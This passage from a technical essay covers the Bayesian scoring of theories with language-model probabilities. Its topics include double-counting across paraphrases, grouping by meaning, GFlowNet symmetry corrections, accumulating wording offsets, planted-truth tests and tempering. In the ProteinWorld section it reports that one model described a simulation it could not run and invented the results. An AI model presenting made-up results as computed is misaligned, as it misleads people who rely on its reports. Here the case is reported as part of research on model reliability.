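When a theory has a program, a better target is the data the program generates. The researcher can train the model to predict those data after each wording. Expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the program's, and all the wordings share a program, so a model that reached the minimum would give the correct probabilities whatever the wording. But a researcher who has the program doesn't need the language model to score that theory. The training is useful only if it carries over to theories that nobody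 can turn into code, and with the Qwen models, the consistency penalty failed to carry over to new tasks.

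## Counting each theory once when it is sampled in many wordings

A theory that people can state in many ways may collect more posterior probability than its rivals, even if every one of its wordings gets the same score. This is a counting problem, so averaging the scores doesn't remove it. A sampler produces strings, and it has sampled a theory whenever it produces any wording of it. The theory's total share of the samples is proportional to

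$$M(T)=\sum_{w\in T} r(w)\,p(D\mid w),$$

where the sum runs over the wordings $w$ of theory $T$, and $r(w)$ is the prior weight on each string.

Suppose a list of hypotheses contains six wordings of theory A, the timer, and two of theory B, the last person out. All eight strings have the same prior weight and score −11 nats. Each string gets a posterior of 1/8, so A gets 6/8 and B 2/8. The odds are 3 to 1 for the timer, although the evidence favours neither theory. This excess, which can be called duplicate mass, adds $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats, to the log odds. It stays the same however much data comes in, so it matters most when the evidence is weak.

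### When the sum is correct

Whether the extra weight is a mistake depends on where the prior came from. The table gives two invented priors for the same eight strings.

| Prior | Each of A's six wordings | Each of B's two wordings | Totals, A to B | After dividing by the number of wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every string | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Same weight for every theory, split among its wordings | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

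In the second row, each string's share is already small because the theory's probability is spread over its wordings. Adding the shares gives the theory's full probability, so a researcher who tries to correct the sum creates a 3 to 1 bias towards B.

As in the second row, a language model splits each theory's total probability among its wordings, though different theories can have different totals. Hu and colleagues use the language model's probabilities as the prior in their GFlowNet reward and predict an answer by summing over every possible string of reasoning, so grouping the strings by meaning first wouldn't change the result. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) also puts the prior on strings. A user describes a problem in plain language, a language model writes about a thousand candidate statistical models as code, and each gets a weight proportional to how well it predicts the data.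 If twenty of the programs are the same model with different variable names, their combined weight correctly reflects how often the language model proposes it. Multiplying each weight by the program's probability under the language model would count the prior twice. That probability is also often unavailable, because some companies don't release it and because a model that reasons first can reach the same program through many passages of reasoning.

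In one of Domke's test problems, the evidence outweighs the number of candidates. A user has recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, with wet and dry days tending to come in runs, and it rained on the last few. Many of the generated programs treat the days as independent, and a plain average over all the programs gives a 57% chance of rain the next day. Weighting by the evidence gives 79%, because one program that models the runs gets most of the weight. Among 1,000 samples, one theory can outnumber another by at most 999 to 1, an advantage of 6.9 nats, and the evidence from a long dataset can easily outweigh that.

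Summing over wordings double-counts theories when the researcher meant to give a prior to each theory. If the researcher thinks the timer and the last person out are equally likely, the two theories should get the same prior, however the eight sentences are split between them. A language model's total for a theory also depends on how often people write about it, which may be a poor guide to whether it is true.

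### The same problem among statistical models

Statisticians have met this problem in regression. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) credits the observation to George, who called it dilution in 1999. If a dataset has ten variables that measure nearly the same thing, many regression models will be nearly identical, and a prior that treats all models alike gives that cluster too much weight. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes the remedy of choosing a prior for the whole cluster first, then dividing it evenly among the models inside. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Durlauf and colleagues used such priors in economics to give each theory equal prior probability.

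That review also describes how Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior with a dilution prior and one other alternative on the same data. The three priors gave about equally good predictions but very different results for which variables belonged in the model. Good predictions therefore don't show that the theories were counted properly.

*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) recommends stacking, which chooses weights that make the combined prediction as good as possible. Duplicating a model doesn't affect the result because the copy adds nothing to the combination. But stacking weights don't give the probability that a theory is true, which we need here.

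### Grouping strings by meaning

Any correction must first identify which strings state the same theory. The usual method comes from semantic entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give an example in which a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats. Combining the first two, which mean the same thing, gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

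Their grouping procedure works for theories too:

1. Put the first string in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next string with one member of each existing group, using an entailment classifier in both directions.
3. Add it to a group if each string entails the other, and start a new group if none matches.
4. Repeat until every string has a group.

If equivalence is exact, comparing a new string with one member of each group is enough, because a string that matches one member matches them all. But classifiers also match strings that differ slightly. "Off at nine" may match "off at about nine", which may match "off around nine or ten", even if the first and last don't match. The groups then depend on the order in which the strings arrive. For a few dozen theories, comparing each string with every member takes little compute.

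Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), an audit by Claude 4.5 with human review found 94% accuracy, and most errors separated answers that belonged together. Both checks used short answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three grouping methods with a human's grouping and found none clearly best. Agreement scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 for a language model, 0.61 to 0.89 for an entailment model, and 0.60 to 0.88 for a method that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups texts whose embeddings are close together.

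Longer texts are harder to group by meaning, because two texts don't entail each other when one adds a claim. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes answers that all named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details. Each answer was counted as a separate meaning, so the measured uncertainty rose to its maximum. Extracting a short answer from each text and grouping those instead fixed this. A theory can safely be shortened this way only if the omitted details affect none of the outcomes under study.

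Embeddings tend to make the opposite error, grouping different theories together. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* took correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. A sentence encoder gave the resulting contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. Grouping by that encoder's similarity scores might well merge "a timer turns the lamp off" with "a timer turns the lamp on".

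If the classifier splits the timer theory's six wordings into two groups and every group gets the same prior, the prior odds are 2 to 1 for the timer instead of 1 to 1. If it merges two rival theories, they share a single prior, and more data can't help distinguish them.

Format also affects the grouping step. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer, so that "Paris" can entail a full sentence. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that adding the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" made a general-purpose classifier miss matches even between nearly identical answers. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system for automated scientific discovery, instead prompts a language model to judge whether two hypotheses have identical contexts, the same variables even if they are named differently, and equivalent statistical relationships. That prompt suits theories better than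 a general question about meaning because it lists what has to match.

### Dividing the weight

Once the strings are in groups, each theory gets its own prior $\pi(T)$, and the wordings divide it between them:

$$P(T\mid D)\propto \pi(T)\sum_{w\in T}q_w\,p(D\mid w),\qquad \sum_{w\in T}q_w=1.$$

The sum is the earlier arithmetic average over wordings. There are two natural choices for the shares $q_w$. Equal shares give each of A's six wordings 1/6 and each of B's two wordings 1/2, so the example comes out at 1 to 1. Shares proportional to probability set $q_w=p(w)/\sum_{w'\in T}p(w')$, so a common phrasing counts for more than a contrived one. When all of a theory's wordings score the same, both choices give the same answer.

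The counts used in the division have to come from a sample drawn before the model saw the data. Suppose A predicts the data better than B by 3 nats, a factor of 20. A sampler that draws from the posterior will then produce A about 20 times as often. Dividing each theory by its number of draws turns that back into 1 to 1, which removes the evidence along with the duplicates. The researcher can still use a posterior sample to find the theories, as long as each one is then scored again with the formula above. Small counts are also noisy. The frequency of a theory that turned up three times in the prior sample is uncertain by about 58%.

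To stop the sampler from producing the excess in the first place, a researcher can assign the reward to the whole class of wordings. The reward for one string becomes

$$R(w)=\pi(T)\,p(D\mid T)\,q_w,$$

where $p(D\mid T)$ is the average likelihood over the theory's wordings. Adding up $R(w)$ over those wordings gives $\pi(T)\,p(D\mid T)$, however many there are. The difficulty is that the shares have to sum to 1 over every wording the sampler might write, including ones nobody has listed. Giving the whole reward to a standard form avoids this.

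### What GFlowNets on graphs have in common with text

GFlowNets began with a version of this problem. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, wanted to build molecules atom by atom and sample each in proportion to its reward $R(x)$. A molecule can have many building orders. They proved that if a sampler treats each order as leading to a separate result, and there are $n(x)$ orders, it produces the molecule with probability

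$$\frac{n(x)R(x)}{\sum_{x'}n(x')R(x')}.$$

A GFlowNet removes the factor $n(x)$ by merging routes that reach the same object. When text is written from left to right, each string has exactly one route, so merging has no effect and the GFlowNet samples strings correctly. But if the object of interest is the theory, each wording is a separate route to it, so the factor $n(x)$ returns.

Merging works only if the training code recognises that two results are the same. In an example from *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024), attaching a new node to any of three interchangeable nodes produces the same graph. Code that treats these as three different actions makes the flow into that graph three times too large. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, measured the effect on a small problem. Their sampler started with six unconnected points, added lines between them, and earned a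 reward of 1 for any connected graph. There are 112 such graphs if the points are interchangeable, and since all earn the same reward, each should come up equally often. Without a correction, each graph came up in proportion to the number of ways of labelling its points. A chain of six points has 360 labellings and the graph with every line drawn has one, so the sampler would produce the chain 360 times as often.

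The sampler also learns an estimate of the total reward, which should have been 112 but was 26,706, almost exactly the number of labelled connected graphs on six points (26,704). Dividing each graph's reward by its number of labellings made the samples uniform and brought the estimate to 112. Correcting the reward at the end worked as well as summing over equivalent actions at every step and took much less computation, although training was slower under one of the two objectives tested.

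For text, a single correction to the final reward should work in principle, but its size is harder to find. A graph's number of labellings follows from its symmetries, which standard software computes quickly, but no formula gives the number of ways to say that a timer turns off a lamp. Counting the wordings would also not be enough, because a language model gives each one a different probability, whereas the graph networks give equivalent actions equal probability.

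The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Kim and colleagues found that building graphs node by node under-samples symmetrical ones, while joining ready-made fragments over-samples symmetrical fragments. In 5,000 molecules, the uncorrected sampler used cyclohexane, a symmetrical ring, 5,220 times, compared with 1,042 times with the correction. Similarly, a theory with many wordings could still be under-sampled if the prior penalises length and all its wordings are long.

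### A worked system: the Verbalized Particle Posterior

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Verbalized Particle Posterior kept ten written hypotheses, called particles. The language model writes the initial particles from a shared prompt and a first batch of data, each at a different temperature. These particles already reflect that batch, so using it again in scoring counts it twice.

One version of the method gives every particle the same weight, so a theory's probability is the share of particles that state it. Because its rule for accepting a revision omits the prior, it treats all strings as equally probable beforehand, so duplicate wordings inflate a theory's probability. The model's tendencies when rewriting then bias the result further.

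The other version, which Zhang and colleagues recommend as the default, repeatedly weights each particle by its likelihood on the last 40 examples, replaces weak particles with copies of strong ones if the weights become too concentrated, and has the language model revise every particle. With the error rate of 0.05, each prediction that a rewording flips changes the odds by a factor of 19, so two flips change them by a factor of 361. With ten particles, duplicates can favour one theory over another by at most 9 to 1, which is a smaller effect than that of one flipped prediction.

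Early in the run, however, the method divides the log-likelihoods by 10 to keep the particles varied. Getting one more example wrong then changes the odds by a factor of only 1.34, so a theory with three times as many particles as its rival can get three more examples wrong and still have more total weight.

The copying step deliberately creates duplicates, the revision step turns some of them into paraphrases, and no step merges them. The method also recomputes the full likelihood after copying, so the same evidence counts twice, first by giving a theory more particles and then by raising the weight of each one. If four particles state theory A, six state theory B, and A gets one more of the 40 examples right, the total weights are 76 to 6, or about 13 to 1. Copying then leaves roughly nine particles for A and one for B. If the revisions don't change either theory and the next batch fits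 both equally well, the weights become 171 to 1 without any new evidence for A. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reweighting is pragmatic and not a formal version of the algorithm.

In one of their tasks, the hidden rule is that a sequence of four integers gets label 1 if its sum is even. The method found the rule in all three runs. In the example they print, the ten particles had collapsed to four paraphrases of the rule, and the heaviest had a weight of 0.111, or one ninth. The effective number of particles (one divided by the sum of the squared weights) ended at 9.00 in the run they tabulate. Treated as a posterior over strings, nine equal weights have an entropy of $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, which suggests a lot of uncertainty. Grouping the strings by meaning leaves one theory and an entropy of about zero. Test accuracy was 100% either way, so it could not have revealed the difference.

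In another task the hidden boundary is a circle. The surviving particles gave radii from 0.45 to 0.69, and all of them classified the test points perfectly. Two-way entailment would correctly treat these as different hypotheses, since a point 0.6 from the center is inside the larger circles but outside the smaller ones. If the question is only whether the boundary is a circle, they should count as one hypothesis, with the prior for "circle" spread over the radii.

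A researcher can turn such a run into a posterior over theories by grouping the final particles by meaning, giving each group its own prior, and scoring each group once on all the data. Grouping also reduces the effect of a flip. If one of four equally weighted paraphrases gets one more example wrong than the others, the theory's average likelihood falls by 0.27 nats, compared with 2.9 nats if it were the only paraphrase.

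## Testing whether a posterior over theories survives the remaining error

Averaging, standard forms and merging duplicates reduce wording error but never eliminate it. The remaining errors add up across observations, so an error too small to notice in one observation can decide the comparison after two hundred.

### How the error grows with the data

Take a theory A, which is right, and a rival B. For observation $i$, let $g_i$ be the log Bayes factor that a perfect scorer would give A over B. The language model's figure differs from it by an offset $b$, the average amount per observation by which the wordings favour B, and by an error $\varepsilon_i$ that varies from one observation to the next. After $n$ observations, A's measured lead is

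$$\hat\Lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i-nb+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i.$$

The first sum is about $ng$, where $g$ is the average of the $g_i$. If the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, their variances add, so their sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt n$. The offset has the same sign every time and adds up to $nb$.

With $\sigma=0.05$ nats, independent errors on 200 reports typically total 0.7 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of 2. A constant offset of 0.05 nats makes each report only about 5% too probable under one theory relative to the other, but over 200 reports it adds up to 10 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

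More data can't outweigh the offset, because the offset and the true evidence both grow in proportion to $n$. Suppose theory A says that the lamp goes off at nine on 90% of nights, theory B says 80%, and A is right. Each night favours A by $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or 0.037 nats on average, but the table adds an offset of 0.05 in B's favour.

| Observations | True lead of A | Typical total of independent errors | Total offset | A's lead with the offset | A's lead if the offset is a quarter as large |
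|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 10 | −2.7 | +4.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.7 | 1.6 | 50 | −13.3 | +24.2 |

*Invented example, in nats. The leads are averages and leave out the independent errors.*

After 1,000 nights, the odds are about 600,000 to 1 for the wrong theory, and every further night makes them worse.

The last column is what averaging can achieve. If each wording has its own offset, independent of the others and with a typical size of 0.05, averaging the log-scores over 16 wordings divides the typical offset by $\sqrt{16}=4$. Over 200 observations that leaves about 2.5 nats, a factor of 12 in the odds. If both theories' wordings have offsets of this size, the error in the difference between them is 1.4 times larger, at 3.5 nats or a factor of 34. (An arithmetic average taken once over the whole dataset would instead follow whichever wording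 had the most favourable offset.)

Errors in the prior do much less harm because they enter the sum only once. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models predicting biased coins often started with a poor prior but then broadly followed Bayes' rule, so enough flips will outweigh a bad prior.

Real errors are often neither independent nor identical. Two reports that both contain "nine" share some of their error, and a third that says "late in the evening" may not. If the errors of any two observations have correlation $\rho$, the total has a standard deviation of

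$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\rho=0.01$, the total error over 200 observations is typically 12 nats, compared with 7 if the errors were independent. Most samples would be too small to reveal a correlation this weak. The independent part of the error is larger up to about $1/\rho$ observations, here 100. Beyond that, the shared part is larger, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the number of observations.

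To see which kind of error dominates, a researcher can plot the cumulative gap between the scores of two wordings of one theory. A gap that grows steadily suggests a constant offset per observation, and one that wanders up and down suggests independent errors. The plot is a weak test for small offsets. With scatter of 0.5 nats per observation, the average over 200 observations is uncertain by 0.035 nats, so an offset of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from zero even though it adds up to 10 nats.

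### When the right theory wins

In the long run, the right theory wins if

$$g>b,$$

that is, if its true lead per observation is larger than the offset against it. With several rivals, the condition has to hold for each of them, and the closest rival is usually the one for which it fails.

The condition gives a rough number of wordings to average over. If the offset between two theories has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ across wordings, averaging over $W$ wordings reduces it to $\sigma_b/\sqrt W$. For the true lead per observation, $g$, to exceed twice this reduced value, $W$ has to be larger than $(2\sigma_b/g)^2$. With $\sigma_b=0.05$ and $g=0.037$, 8 wordings are enough. If $g$ were 0.01, it would take just over 100, and by then the error shared by all wordings would probably be the larger problem.

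Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a quick answer, since the evidence itself varies. A night on which the lamp goes off favours A by 0.12 nats, and a night on which it stays on counts against A by 0.69. Together with the independent wording error, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.25 nats per night. For A to be ahead about 98% of the time, the number of nights has to exceed

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.25}{g-b}\right)^2,$$

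which is about 180 with no offset and about 420 with the reduced offset of 0.0125.

When a researcher scores each observation in its own prompt and knows how often each report should occur under A, there is a direct check. The measured lead per observation is

$$\hat g=\sum_y p_A(y)\,\bigl[S_A(y)-S_B(y)\bigr],$$

where $p_A(y)$ is the probability that theory A really gives report $y$, and $S_A(y)$ and $S_B(y)$ are the model's scores. Suppose A leads by 0.1 nats whenever the report says the lamp went off and trails by 1.1 nats whenever it says the lamp stayed on. A then scores higher on nine nights in ten, but $\hat g$ is $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times1.1=-0.02$, so A loses in the long run even when A is true. (Both figures are invented.)

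### A test protocol

The tests below check the whole procedure at once, from wording to posterior, both on the actual theories and on data with a known answer.

1. Fix the wordings, the templates, the priors and the rule for declaring a winner before scoring anything.
2. Score every observation under every wording and template, and store each score separately.
3. Recompute the posterior for each combination of wording and template.
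4. Plant a known truth, by generating data from each theory in turn and checking whether that theory wins.
5. Compare the result with an exact posterior wherever one exists.

Step 3 is arithmetic on stored scores, so it needs no further model calls. With five theories, ten wordings each and four templates, there are 40 posteriors if all the theories use the same style of wording, and 400,000 if each theory may use any of its ten. A random sample of a few thousand of those is enough. The write-up should give the range that covers the middle 90% of the posteriors and the share of combinations in which each theory leads. For the lamp, the timer's posterior runs from 0.12 to 0.88, and the timer leads in a third of the combinations. With ten reports like Tuesday's, its posterior would run from almost 0 to almost 1.

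*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two language models with people on a reasoning task about who performs surgery. The order of the questions changed the posteriors, particularly for the models. So a researcher who asks a model to state its prior, then the likelihood, then the posterior should also ask in another order.

A further check needs no outside answer. Before seeing the data, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is, should equal the prior:

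$$\sum_y p(y)\,P(A\mid y)=P(A).$$

Yamin and colleagues use this rule, the law of iterated expectation, to test stated beliefs. Suppose a model gives the timer a prior of 0.5, and a posterior of 0.7 if the lamp goes off at nine and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the model also gives the lamp a 0.6 chance of going off, the weighted average of the posteriors is 0.54. That is 0.04 above the stated prior, so the model's answers are inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues add that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a consistent probability distribution, so failing the test doesn't prove that the stated numbers are insincere.

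Step 4 is the most informative and takes the most care. The researcher writes down how often each outcome should occur under each theory, draws outcomes at random using those frequencies, and inserts them into the real reports, changing nothing else. Program-written reports would be more uniform than real ones and would hide the vocabulary clashes that cause much of the trouble. If the researcher scores reports separately and they come in only eight distinct forms, then five theories, ten wordings and four templates require 1,600 scorings, which can be reused for any number of simulated datasets.

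The test should treat each theory in turn as the true one, because an offset that helps A when A is true will hurt B when B is true. Testing only the favourite would miss this. Twenty datasets per theory is a reasonable start, but even if the true theory wins on all twenty, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The researcher should also check that when the winning theory gets a posterior of about 90%, it is the true one about 90% of the time.

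I also suggest planting a truth that isn't on the list, such as a lamp that goes off at a random time. The posterior over the listed theories has to sum to 1, so one of them will come out ahead even though all of them are false. If that theory gets 99.9%, a high posterior in the real study is weaker evidence for a theory than it seems.

### Comparison with an exact posterior

The hardest test compares a model's posterior with the correct one. Filbry and colleagues found in Dutch-book tests that models were much less coherent across chats than within one. They also ran two experiments on updating.

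The first test uses an invented setting called ProteinWorld. A language model makes up the names of proteins, attributes and experiments, and random numbers fix how they relate, so a model under test can't draw on anything it has read. Each of five worlds has eight proteins, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. Each protein is the right answer in one run, for 40 runs in total. The model under test receives a prior, the exact distributions and the results so far, and returns a probability for every protein. In the simple version, each experiment reveals an attribute exactly and a formula gives the correct posterior. In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another and the measurements are noisy, so the reference posterior comes from Monte Carlo simulation, which averages over many random draws.

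The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference to the model's answer,

$$\sum_\theta p_{\text{ref}}(\theta)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{model}}(\theta)}.$$

With the terms in this order, discarding a theory that is still viable raises the divergence far more than keeping one that isn't. Filbry and colleagues raise every model probability to at least one in a million so that a zero doesn't make the divergence infinite.

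One example from the simple version shows the typical error. After one measurement, the correct posterior gave Xylocorein 0.967 and Nebulase 0.033. Gemma 4 31B, answering without a reasoning step, gave 0.643 and 0.357. It favoured the right protein but updated much too little, with log-odds of 0.6 nats when the correct value was 3.4. With reasoning switched on, the model worked out each protein's likelihood in turn and reproduced the correct figures to three decimals.

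Five open models with roughly 14 to 35 billion parameters did both experiments without reasoning, and none updated accurately. By the end, the probability they gave to the true answer was on average more than 30 points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments. Three of the models could also reason, and with reasoning their divergence on the simple version stayed close to zero regardless of how many experiments had run. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off by the token limit.

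On the hard version reasoning wasn't enough. The table gives the posterior that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in one example after two experiments.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
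| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

*Posteriors from Filbry and colleagues; divergences calculated from them.*

With reasoning only, the model correctly recognized that it needed a simulation, described one it could not run, and invented the results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it replaced the distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. No later evidence can restore a theory whose probability is exactly zero. With a Python environment, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws and came within 0.014 of the reference for every protein.

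The second experiment is 20 Questions, with 40 target animals and up to 20 questions each. The model keeps a changing list of candidate animals and rates how well each one fits all the answers so far. Nobody can specify the true probability that a given animal gets a "yes", so the reference posterior multiplies together the model's own probabilities for each question and animal. The experiment tests whether the model's ratings are consistent with those probabilities. Reasoning strongly reduced the divergence between the ratings and the reference posterior in all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

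Some of the inconsistency in 20 Questions may come from the prompt templates. The prompt for the posterior asks whether an animal fits every earlier answer, while the prompt for the reference tells the model to play the answerer with that animal in mind. These prompts could give different probabilities even if the model updated perfectly.

ProteinWorld avoids this problem by giving every theory as a table of means and variances. A theory in ordinary words doesn't specify a likelihood, so a model has to translate a phrase like "a worn timer" into a probability, and wording affects that translation. The success of reasoning models on ProteinWorld shows that they can do the arithmetic when given the numbers. A useful extension would be to describe the same distributions in words, in several ways (e.g. "usually low, but it varies a lot"), and measure how far the posteriors spread.

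### Models whose updates don't follow Bayes' rule

An exact posterior isn't available for most theories, so the next best test is to compare a model's stated or measured posterior with the one that follows from its own prior and likelihoods.

Imran and colleagues made this comparison with token log-probabilities across 6,460 combinations of evidence, conversation history and pairs of candidate answers. They call the correlation between the predicted and observed updates the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and it also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. The updates were too small, as described earlier, and were sometimes in the wrong direction. In the best model tested, a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, the predicted and observed updates raised the probability of the same candidate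 relative to the other in only 76% of cases.

An update may be too small because the model is too cautious or because its likelihoods are too extreme. Imran and colleagues found that updates fell furthest short when the evidence was an improbable string, and they suspect that this explains the pattern. That at least partly supports the second explanation, because an improbable string leaves more room for vocabulary effects unrelated to which candidate is right. The study covers only pretrained models that were not further trained as assistants, so the slopes may not carry over to current chat systems.

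*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* found something similar in stated probabilities. The models' posteriors were often close to the maximum, largely because their stated likelihoods were extreme.

The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They treat a language model as an information processing rule, an idea that the statistician Arnold Zellner proposed in 1988. As *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) sets it out, such a rule takes in a prior $\pi$ and a likelihood $L$, and puts out a distribution $q$ over the theories together with $p(y)$, the overall probability of the data. Zellner measured the information in each by its average negative logarithm under $q$. The input minus the output is

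$$\mathbb E_q\bigl[-\log\pi-\log L\bigr]-\mathbb E_q\bigl[-\log q-\log p(y)\bigr]=\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{q}{\pi L/p(y)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the divergence of $q$ from the Bayesian posterior $\pi L/p(y)$. It is zero when the rule is Bayes' rule and positive otherwise. For the Xylocorein example it is 0.59 nats.

Chen and colleagues use this information processing gap to test several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian computation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified, meaning that the likelihoods are wrong.

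Offsets in the likelihoods could explain why the heuristic performs better on the task than an exact calculation. The exact calculation adds up every error in the likelihoods along with the evidence, while a heuristic that updates too little is also less affected by those errors. The heuristic may instead draw on knowledge that never entered the likelihoods. Better task performance alone can't distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, a researcher could get the same benefit by weakening the likelihoods, but if the second is right, calculating from the scores discards useful knowledge.

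Heuristic updates can also be worse. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B about opponents' hands in two-player poker. Across 1,084 answers, the model's beliefs were closer to a calculation that used only the cards than to one that also used the opponent's bets.

### Tempering, wider uncertainty and declining to rank

Tempering weakens the likelihood by raising it to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

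$$P(T\mid D)\propto\pi(T)\,p(D\mid T)^{\beta}.$$

The evidence in nats and the error are then both multiplied by $\beta$. For example, a lead of 10 nats becomes 5 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

The measured wording error gives a way to choose $\beta$. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the lead between two theories across wordings and templates. If the true lead is normally distributed around the measured one with that spread, averaging the posterior over the possible leads gives approximately the same answer as tempering with

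$$\beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}},$$

where $\pi$ is now the number 3.14 and the two theories have equal priors.

| Wording error $s$ (nats) | $\beta$ | Posterior for a lead of 3 nats | Posterior for a lead of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.9998 |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

*Calculated from the formula.*

The value of $\beta$ has to change as data come in. An offset makes $s$ grow in proportion to $n$, as the lead does, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the measured lead is about as large as the typical error, the posterior levels off near 0.84, the chance that a normally distributed error of that size hasn't changed the winner, however many observations follow. With a fixed $\beta$, the posterior still approaches certainty, only more slowly, because a fixed fraction of a growing lead also grows without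 limit.

Another way to set $\beta$ is to try several values on the planted datasets and keep the one that gives the planted truth the highest average posterior log-probability. This also accounts for the error that all the wordings share, which $s$ can't include. The fitted value suits the real data only to the extent that the planted data resemble them.

With equal priors, tempering never changes which theory ranks first, so if an offset has put the wrong theory ahead, tempering only lowers that theory's posterior probability. If the scores were already right, tempering with $\beta$ at 0.16 means a researcher needs about six times as many observations to reach the same posterior.

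Sometimes the scores can't rank the theories. A simple rule is to declare a winner only if its lead is at least twice $s$ and it leads in, say, 90% of the combinations of wording and template. In the earlier example with 200 nights, the measured lead of 4.8 nats falls just short of the 5 required when the error is 2.5. The rule can also eliminate some theories without ranking the rest. If three of five theories trail by 30 nats and the other two are within 2 nats of each other, the researcher can drop the three and call the other two tied.

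The researcher can use the planted datasets to measure how often the rule declines to choose a theory and how often it is wrong when it does choose. A rule that declines on 70% of the datasets and is right on the rest is safe but may not be worth running. Before collecting more data to break a tie, the researcher should check whether the gap between the theories grows faster with more data than the gap between the wordings. If it doesn't, writing a program to compute the likelihood or rewriting the reports is a better use of the effort.

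### Beliefs that steer a search

Wording error does more harm when a system uses its beliefs to decide what to do next, because the error then affects which data it collects. *AutoDiscovery* searches for scientific findings by looking for hypotheses where the evidence changes a language model's beliefs. Its original version counted a hypothesis as surprising if the evidence moved the model's average belief across a threshold, usually 0.5. A shift from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore counted, even though a much larger shift from 0.55 to 0.95 didn't.

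The follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), requires a shift of at least 0.3 instead. The system measures a belief by sampling several answers from five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and averaging their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The main change is to the prior. Before a new test, the system shows the model the 25 most similar hypotheses it has already tested, with their results, and asks for its belief again. In runs of 200 hypotheses in five fields, this lowered the number of surprising findings from about 85 to 53, which suggests that many of the original surprises followed from earlier results.

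The study tests stability with three repeat runs in each field, a check on how many earlier results to include, and a check on reasoning effort. It doesn't reword a hypothesis and elicit the belief again. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs depend on prompting choices, sampling variance and calibration. The repeat runs measure sampling variance but not the effect of prompting choices.

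Rewording can push a hypothesis over the threshold for counting as surprising. Suppose, with invented figures, that rewording moves the prior belief and the later belief by 0.1 each, independently. The shift between them would then have a wording error of 0.14, and a hypothesis whose true shift is 0.2 would cross the threshold about a quarter of the time. Using the same wording for both beliefs should cancel part of this error, as using one template does when comparing two theories.

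Wording can also affect the score through retrieval. The system finds similar hypotheses by comparing embeddings, so a reworded hypothesis may bring up different earlier results. The wording then changes the evidence as well as how the model interprets it. To prevent this, the system can retrieve once for each hypothesis, using a standard wording, and keep those results fixed while the wording in the prompt varies.

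### Keeping the books outside the model

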